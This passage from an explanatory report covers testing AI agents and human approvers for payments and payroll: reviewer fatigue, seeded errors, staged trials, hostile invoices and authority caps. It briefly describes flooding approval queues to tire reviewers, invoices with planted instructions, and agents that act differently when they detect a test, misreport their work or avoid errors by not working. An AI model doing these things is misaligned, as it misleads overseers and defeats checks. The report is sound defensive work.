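Checking the largest payments stops more than twice as much money as skimming all 400. The company could also hire two more reviewers and check every payment, which would catch $14,000 a day. That is only $700 more than one person can catch by checking the largest 180, and the difference would barely cover the new reviewers' wages.

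*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how extra approval requests can do harm by tiring reviewers. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the queue with harmless requests before submitting a harmful one. The model includes no data on real reviewers, but the results of Anthropic's test are consistent with it.

A company should decide how large the approval queue can be before it sets the rules for what goes into it. If the rules send an approver more than they can check, the agent should hold the payments until someone has checked them, even if the review is late.

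### Better ways to use the same hours

An approver can judge one complete payment batch, with its exceptions listed, more easily than 400 separate requests. The higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code and the calculation above both support this. But small payments then get no individual check, so a mistake repeated across many of them could pass.

A company can catch errors the AI misses by checking a random sample of the payments that nobody would otherwise review. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, recommends that staff look for errors among the transactions the AI matched with high confidence, as well as review those it held back. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for American food benefits. Reviewing only the cases the AI flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, even when the AI found every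 error it was capable of detecting. Adding ordinary reviews raised that number to 27, because people also found errors in cases the AI hadn't flagged.

If someone checks a sample of 20 small payments a day, the company learns its error rate over a month or two, but by then most of the wrong payments will already have gone out.

**Seeded errors.** The company can slip a known mistake into the queue, such as an invoice with a changed account number, and see whether the approver catches it. Software has to stop the payment even if the approver accepts it. This is the only one of these remedies that directly measures attention, but a precise measurement takes many seeded errors, which take time to accumulate. If an approver catches 14 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%.

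Planting errors in the work may not keep people alert for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so this is weak evidence. Feedback may help more. After participants saw the results of their first round of work, they fixed 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice could also explain some of the gain.

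The most direct way for approvers to avoid relying on the agent's summary is to look up the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the value of lookups with an AI reviewer that checked drafts based on companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught none of the seeded errors when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A person might do worse because people get bored, but a person also needs to see the right figure to find a wrong one.

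The first lookup helped the most, so a busy approver should choose it carefully. For a payment, the approver should probably check the supplier's verified bank account in the company's own records rather than a document the agent attached.

**Batch checks on totals** use ordinary software to compare the total about to be paid with the amount the company expects to pay. At Citibank, the payment was about 115 times the interest due, so even a crude limit would have stopped it. This check costs almost nothing and isn't affected by fatigue, but it misses small errors and errors that cancel each other out, as the overtime example showed.

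These remedies suit different mistakes, so combining them makes sense. In six hours, the accountant with 400 payments could check the largest 140 for two minutes each, looking up the bank account every time. A random sample of 30 smaller payments would take another hour, leaving 20 minutes to review the totals. The company could hide one seeded error among the large payments each week.

### Does approval protect the company or just move the blame?

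Critics argue that an approver often can't check the work and is there mainly to take the blame when it goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that companies should stop pretending human approval of coding agents works as designed. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarized the experiment with personnel and banking professionals, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

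The law does little to settle this. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the companies that use the systems. Knowing about the bias doesn't help an approver much if they have 54 seconds per payment.

Anthropic's test provides the strongest evidence for the critics. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the rest, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who sees only the text that an automated check sees may catch almost nothing more.

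Supporters of approval reply that imperfect review still prevents harm. Even with the least informative screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found in real recruiting data that recruiters' oversight made shortlists fairer to both sexes than the AI's recommendations alone, though it didn't remove the bias. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent that used websites helped it avoid manipulative designs, but they focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the manipulation themselves.

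Imperfect review can also be worth its cost. In the earlier example of $80,000 supplier payments, an approver who caught only 13.6% of the mistakes would save about $76 per payment, and each review would cost about $3. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, despite its evidence that reviewers miss most dangerous commands.

Critics of human approval are therefore right about long queues of small requests, while its supporters are right about a few large payments. Both sides have weaker evidence about accountability, because these experiments measured mistakes, not whether signing made anyone behave better. A named approver can fairly be held responsible only for what they had the time, evidence and authority to check.

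The company should record what the screen showed, how long the approver had and which documents they opened. If an approver with ten payments a day ignores a changed account number highlighted on the screen, the mistake is largely theirs. If the same thing happens on the 390th payment of the day, the manager who set the size of the queue should share responsibility.

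## Testing an agent before giving it authority

Since approvers miss many of an agent's mistakes, a company should find out how often the agent makes them before letting it change live records. No single test can show this. The stages below run from the safest to the most realistic, and an agent should pass each one before starting the next.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
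| Replaying past months on a copy of the system | How often the agent reaches a known right answer | How it handles situations that didn't arise in those months |
| Seeded errors and faults | Whether it notices particular problems | Whether it would notice others |
| Hostile documents | Whether known tricks work on it | Whether a new trick would |
| Shadow run beside staff | How it handles current work | What happens once its changes take effect |
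| Real authority under low caps | Whether the whole process works, including corrections and complaints | How it handles cases above the caps |

### Replaying past months

To test an agent on a past month, such as March, an engineer restores the accounting system as it stood on March 1, on a server that can't reach the bank or send email. Software then gives the agent March's invoices in the order they arrived and compares the agent's entries with the correct ones.

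The agent's entries should be compared with the company's records after the audit and any later corrections, because the entries staff first made include mistakes. The copy of the records used in the test must not reveal the corrected entries. If it contains a supplier's credit note from April, for example, the agent can learn from it that a March invoice was wrong, which no clerk knew at the time.

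A replay should cover several months in a row. In AccountingBench, the 2025 test of month-end closes, the best models' balances were typically within 1% of an accountant's after the first month but more than 15% off later in the year, according to the financial news site ifa.

Staff also learn things that they never record in the system. If a clerk phoned a supplier about a strange invoice, the records may show only the corrected amount. Testers should count it as correct when an agent refers such an invoice to a person.

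The company should set aside a few months of records for testing and keep them from the people writing the agent's instructions. If those people adjust the instructions until the agent gets every old invoice right, its results on those invoices no longer show how it will do on new ones.

### Seeding errors and faults

A company might receive only two or three duplicate invoices in a year, too few to show whether an agent catches them. Testers can add more, along with empty fields, wrong totals and short deliveries. A company can copy the method used by Tumpati and colleagues, who started with documents that agreed, then changed one detail so that they knew exactly what the model should report. Their 23 kinds of contradiction include tax totals that don't add up and invalid tax exemption certificates.

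Testers should also include cases likely to cause mistakes that agents have made elsewhere. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a spreadsheet test by Poeltl and colleagues, one agent entered a payroll tax payment as money coming in, and another modeled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46.

The test should also include tool failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time while 15 models worked on general research and customer service tasks. Most models did nearly as well as they did without the failures. They had more trouble when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, so a company should test several versions of each request.

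Agents do much worse when a tool fails without saying so. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave agents an unclear reply after they tried to change a record. In half the trials the change had gone through, and in the other half it hadn't:

| Reply to the change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, change saved | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, change not saved | 14 of 180 |

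The unclear reply appeared in 310 trials. In 235 of them, the agent neither successfully looked up the record nor managed to repeat the change, and it usually submitted its work anyway. The 15 models tested were fairly small and available for anyone to download, so the strongest models may do better. Still, an agent that gets an unclear reply instead of an error message has to check for itself whether something is wrong. A company should therefore include in its tests a tool that replies "request received" but saves nothing.

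Another useful test is to correct the agent's information halfway through a task, because suppliers often replace an invoice after sending it. When agents started with outdated information and then received a correction, they failed 52 of the 129 tasks they had completed when they had the right information from the start. They also completed 20 tasks they had failed with the right information, so part of the change was chance.

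### Adding hostile documents

Zhu and colleagues caution that their test doesn't measure resistance to attack, and neither do seeded errors. To measure it, a tester has to write invoices designed to deceive the agent. Some should contain planted instructions, both visible and hidden, and others only a false bank account number. The tester should also include a few requests from an employee who has no right to make them.

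After each failed attempt to trick the agent, the tester should read its response and use it to improve the next attempt, as a patient thief would. Even if none of 300 hostile invoices works, the company can't conclude that fewer than 1% of a real thief's invoices would, because a thief doesn't choose invoices at random.

The tester should also check the agent's permissions by using its login to send forbidden commands, such as a change to a supplier's account number. If the system refuses them, it will still refuse them after the company changes models, as long as the permissions stay the same.

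### Shadow runs and parallel pay runs

In a shadow run, staff do their work as usual while the agent handles the same cases on a copy of the system. Nobody applies its output. Staff should finish each case before they see the agent's version, or they may simply agree with it.

The staff answers used to test an agent aren't always right. Suppose an agent and a clerk each process the same 2,000 invoices and disagree on 60. A third person examines the 60 without knowing who gave which answer, and finds that only the agent was wrong on 25, only the clerk on 30, and both on 5. Treating the clerk as correct would give the agent 60 errors, twice its actual 30. The third person should also check a sample of the invoices on which they agreed, since both may have accepted a forged one.

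Payroll departments already do something similar, called a parallel run, when they change software. They compare each employee's gross pay, deductions and take-home pay in the old and new systems, and keep paying people from the old one until they can explain every difference. Wood lists parallel runs among the checks payroll teams still need before releasing the bank file.

One way to test a payroll agent is to have staff enter the month's changes in the live system while the agent enters them in a copy. The same payroll software then calculates both runs, so any difference in the results comes from what the agent or the staff entered.

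Canada assessed Dayforce, the software due to replace its Phoenix payroll system, by comparing it with the current system in a parallel check. The government's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* says Dayforce behaved as expected in the comparison and met 85% of the requirements within the test's scope. Dayforce is ordinary payroll software, but the same method would work for an agent.

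The old system is an imperfect standard for judging a new one. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), the department's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, puts federal pay accuracy at 98.4% at the end of 2025. If 1.6% of payslips are wrong, a flawless replacement would differ from the old system on about 80 payslips in every 5,000. Somebody has to investigate each difference, because the new system may have caused some of them.

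Doing the work twice is also expensive. The Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2026) heard that the department had cut three years from its schedule, partly to limit the cost and complexity of running two pay systems at once. A shadow run for one agent is much smaller, but it still takes staff time, so the company should set an end date.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which is a weakness of all the earlier stages. Invented company names or an unusually tidy database could reveal the test, and the agent might then be more careful than in ordinary work. Shadow runs help because real invoices from that morning offer fewer clues. The company should also keep words such as "test" out of the system's name and the agent's instructions. If the agent makes many more errors in the shadow run than in the replay, the earlier results were too optimistic, whatever the reason.

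A shadow run can't show how an agent's mistakes build up. Each morning the agent starts from records that staff kept, so it never has to work with its own errors from the day before.

### Scoring the records, not the agent's report

An agent's report does not reliably show whether it did the work correctly. Liu and colleagues scored agents' replies and the resulting database separately. Across 124 combinations of model and surrounding software, the median rate was 74.9% for a correct reply, 82.6% for a correct database, and 67.9% for both. Scoring only the reply or only the database would have overstated the agents' performance.

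An agent's final report can also be less accurate than the work behind it. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was correct only 6.7% of the time, but when Tumpati and colleagues used ordinary software to add up the model's journal entries, they got the correct balance sheet 47.3% of the time.

As with IT changes, software should compare the whole database before and after each task, not just the record the agent was supposed to change. Rana and Ivanov put unrelated records in their test system and checked that agents did not change them.

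The scoring needs testing as well. A program that does nothing should score zero, and the known right answer should get full marks. Rana and Ivanov confirmed both for all 300 of their tasks. They note that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an older airline customer service test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of that test's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

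A company should measure how many cases an agent finishes as well as how many it gets wrong, because an agent can avoid mistakes by not doing the work. One model in Zhu and colleagues' test completed no tasks but also broke none of the rules on how to do them.

Each task also needs several attempts. If an agent fails on a particular invoice one time in ten, five attempts have a 41% chance of revealing the problem, and 20 have an 88% chance. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

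Finally, errors should count according to what they cost. Here are two imaginary agents that each processed 1,000 invoices:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expense account, $15 each to correct | 20 | 1 |
| Payment to the wrong supplier, $18,000 lost | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | 20 | 2 |
| Total cost | $300 | $18,015 |

Agent B makes a tenth as many errors as Agent A, but its errors cost 60 times as much in total. A single expensive error is partly bad luck, though, and Agent A might make the same one next month. The company should therefore list severe errors separately and set a strict limit for them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. In their customer service tests, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

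### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With a higher error rate, the company would probably have seen at least one error.

Three clean monthly pay runs for 5,000 employees give 15,000 correct payslips:

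| Correct payslips, with no errors | Error rate could still be | Wrong payslips a month among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | 1 |

Even a perfect record over three months is consistent with an error rate of one wrong payslip a month. If the trials include one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two errors it rises to about 6.3/n.

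The true limit is higher, because payslips aren't independent. Suppose the agent entered 40 pay rules that together cover all 5,000 employees. A wrong rule is wrong for everyone it covers, so the 15,000 payslips are mainly evidence that 40 rules were right. For the next rule the agent enters, the limit is closer to 3/40, or 7.5%, and one mistake could affect hundreds of people.

For errors that spoil a whole pay run, such as using last month's timesheets, the company has only three trials. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the error rate. Zhu and colleagues note the same limitation in their own study, whose 1,080 trials covered only 24 tasks and so weren't 1,080 independent problems.

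A trial can also miss cases that arise only at certain times of year. Pay runs from March to May include no December bonuses and no new tax rates in January. Even a large number of correct payslips from those months is very little evidence that the agent can handle year-end, so the company should also replay the pay runs from the previous December and January.

An agent needs a much higher success rate on each task if a company relies on it to get many in a row right. An agent that gets a whole pay run right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting eight in a row right, if the runs are independent. To have a 95% chance, it would need to get each run right 99.4% of the time.

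### How public test systems work and what they omit

Researchers have built several test copies of business software. Rana and Ivanov's test, ERP-Bench, starts every task with a fresh Odoo database of customers, suppliers, stock and prices. Ten experienced ERP practitioners spent about 40 hours describing and reviewing typical work, from which the researchers drew 29 patterns. Software turned these patterns into tasks and worked out the best solution to each. It also checks the final records, running an average of about 56 checks on easy tasks and 123 on hard ones.

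Bechard and colleagues built similar copies of ServiceNow, the programming platform GitLab and the ERP system ERPNext, each with its own isolated data. Liu and colleagues wrote their tasks with a language model, had people review 852 candidates, and chose the final 420 from the 574 that passed.

These tests let a company reject an agent that can't handle ordinary records, but they omit much of what makes back-office work difficult. ERP-Bench leaves out negotiation, asking a person for help, and any evidence outside the system, and its instructions are clearer than many real requests. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't by itself show that an agent is reliable enough to deploy.

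Some tests require few changes to records. The accounts payable questions in *FORCE-Bench* (2026), for example, include how many invoices are waiting for approval. An agent that answers them well can find information in an ERP system, but it may still make mistakes when posting an invoice.

A public score also depends on the software around the model. In Liu and colleagues' test, one model passed between 53.6% and 69.0% of the tasks, depending on which agent software ran it. A company therefore has to test the exact combination of model and agent software it plans to use.

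### What published trials report

No company or government appears to have published a full trial, with error rates, of an agent that changes payroll or accounting records on its own. Canada has come closest with its AI Virtual Assistant, which helps pay advisors work through the cases left by the Phoenix pay system. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a prototype running on synthetic data. The radio station CKOM later reported that 30 advisors had used the assistant to process more than 4,300 transactions over a few months.

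In June 2025 the official in charge set a target of 160,000 cases in 15 months, according to The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’*. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* says an advisor must review and approve each case. None of these accounts reports how often advisors rejected the assistant's work, the figure another employer would most want to know.

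The pay center processed 104,000 transactions between February 26 and March 25, 2026, 25,000 of them through automation, but its monthly figures don't separate the assistant's work from that of other software. Accuracy reached 98.8% in one pay run, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026). The department had also hired and trained more advisors, so the assistant may have contributed little to that result.

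A different Canadian trial shows how to widen a system's use in steps and publish the results each time. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested an AI service that answers questions about government programs:

| Trial | Web pages offering the service | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 2 | 1,763 | 94% |
| October–November 2025 | 12 | 2,866 | 95% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 112 | 3,222 | 96.7% |

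The service can't change anyone's records, so its accuracy doesn't show how well an agent with write access would perform. Accuracy of 96.7% would also be far too low for unattended payments.

### Granting authority and testing again

A company should write its criteria for giving an agent authority before the first test, because people who have spent months preparing the agent will want to switch it on and may find reasons to excuse a poor result. The criteria should state how many cases somebody must check, how many errors of each kind the company will accept, and which unusual cases must have come up during testing. Someone outside the project should decide whether the agent has met them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot.

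An agent's real authority should start with low caps and cover only a small group. Canada plans to move one agency to Dayforce and then two departments, a far more gradual start than it made with Phoenix.

The company should rerun its tests after any change to the model, the prompt or a tool. Until the agent passes, it should only prepare drafts for approval. Testers should compare the old and new versions case by case. If the new version fixes 12 errors but misses three duplicate invoices that the old one caught, it may be worse even though it makes fewer errors overall.

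An agent should also be retested when the company's rules change. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent checks a $45,000 invoice against a written procedure whose standard process covers anything under $50,000. The company had since begun requiring the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. The agent also ignored a field in the supplier's record that called for this review. After such a change, somebody should update the agent's instructions and test the agent with invoices just above and below the new limit.

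A company can run the same 200 test invoices every week to catch model updates that the vendor hasn't announced. This costs little because software does the scoring.

### A plan for one supplier-invoice agent

A hypothetical company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, or about 95 each working day. It wants an agent to match them with orders and delivery records, post the ones that agree and refer the rest to a clerk. People will still add suppliers and release payments.

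The company defines a severe error as one that would pay the wrong account, pay a bill twice or overpay by more than $500. A minor error, such as a wrong expense account, costs only staff time. These pass marks are illustrative, and a company with larger invoices might want stricter ones:

| Stage | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 3,000 invoices from all 12 months of last year, in order | No severe errors and at most 30 minor ones; the agent completes at least 60% of the invoices itself |
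| Seeded errors and faults | 200 cases, five attempts each | It stops every duplicate and every changed account number on all five attempts, and catches 95% of other problems |
| Hostile documents | 100 documents, then two days of new attempts by a tester | No record changes except the draft of the invoice itself, and the system refuses every forbidden command sent through the agent's login |
| Shadow run | Two months of live invoices, including the end of a quarter | No severe errors, and minor errors cost no more than the clerks' own |

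If the agent completes 1,800 of the 3,000 replayed invoices and makes no severe errors on them, its severe error rate could still be 0.17%. At that rate, it would make about two severe errors a month on the 1,200 invoices it would handle, which is one reason to keep people in charge of releasing payments.

The agent then starts posting live invoices, in three steps:

| Step | Largest invoice | Daily limits | Share a clerk checks before payment | When it can move up |
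|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 20 invoices, $5,000 in total | All | After 1,000 checked invoices |
| 2 | $2,000 | 40 invoices, $25,000 in total | A random half | After another 1,000 checked invoices |
| 3 | $5,000 | 60 invoices, $50,000 in total | A random quarter | It stays here, and a clerk approves anything larger |

To move up, the agent must have made no severe errors and no more than ten minor ones in those 1,000 checked invoices. By the end of step 2, the agent will have posted about 2,000 invoices in that step, but the clerk will have checked only half of them, so the upper limit on its severe error rate is 0.3%, not 0.15%. At full speed, reaching step 3 takes 100 working days, or about five months.

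The company also writes down when the agent loses authority:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A severe error, a change outside the agent's permissions or a gap in its log | Disables its login at once; after a repair, the agent repeats all the tests and restarts at step 1 |
| More than five minor errors in the last 500 checked invoices | Moves it down one step and looks for the cause |
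| A new model, prompt, tool or purchasing rule | Lets it prepare only drafts until it passes the first three stages again and a two-week shadow run |

The limit of five minor errors per 500 invoices is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the agent's usual minor error rate is 0.5%, it will exceed the limit by chance in only about 4% of batches. If the rate rises to 2%, it will exceed the limit in about 93% of them. At step 3, the clerk needs about seven weeks to check 500 invoices, so the weekly run of 200 test invoices may reveal a problem sooner.

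Any accounts clerk can suspend the agent, but only the head of accounting can restore it. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* (2026) lists instant revocation, transaction caps and audit trails among the essential safeguards. Clerks will hesitate to suspend the agent if nobody can take over its work. Processing 1,200 invoices a month by hand takes 100 hours at five minutes each, so the plan has to name the people who would do it and give them regular practice.
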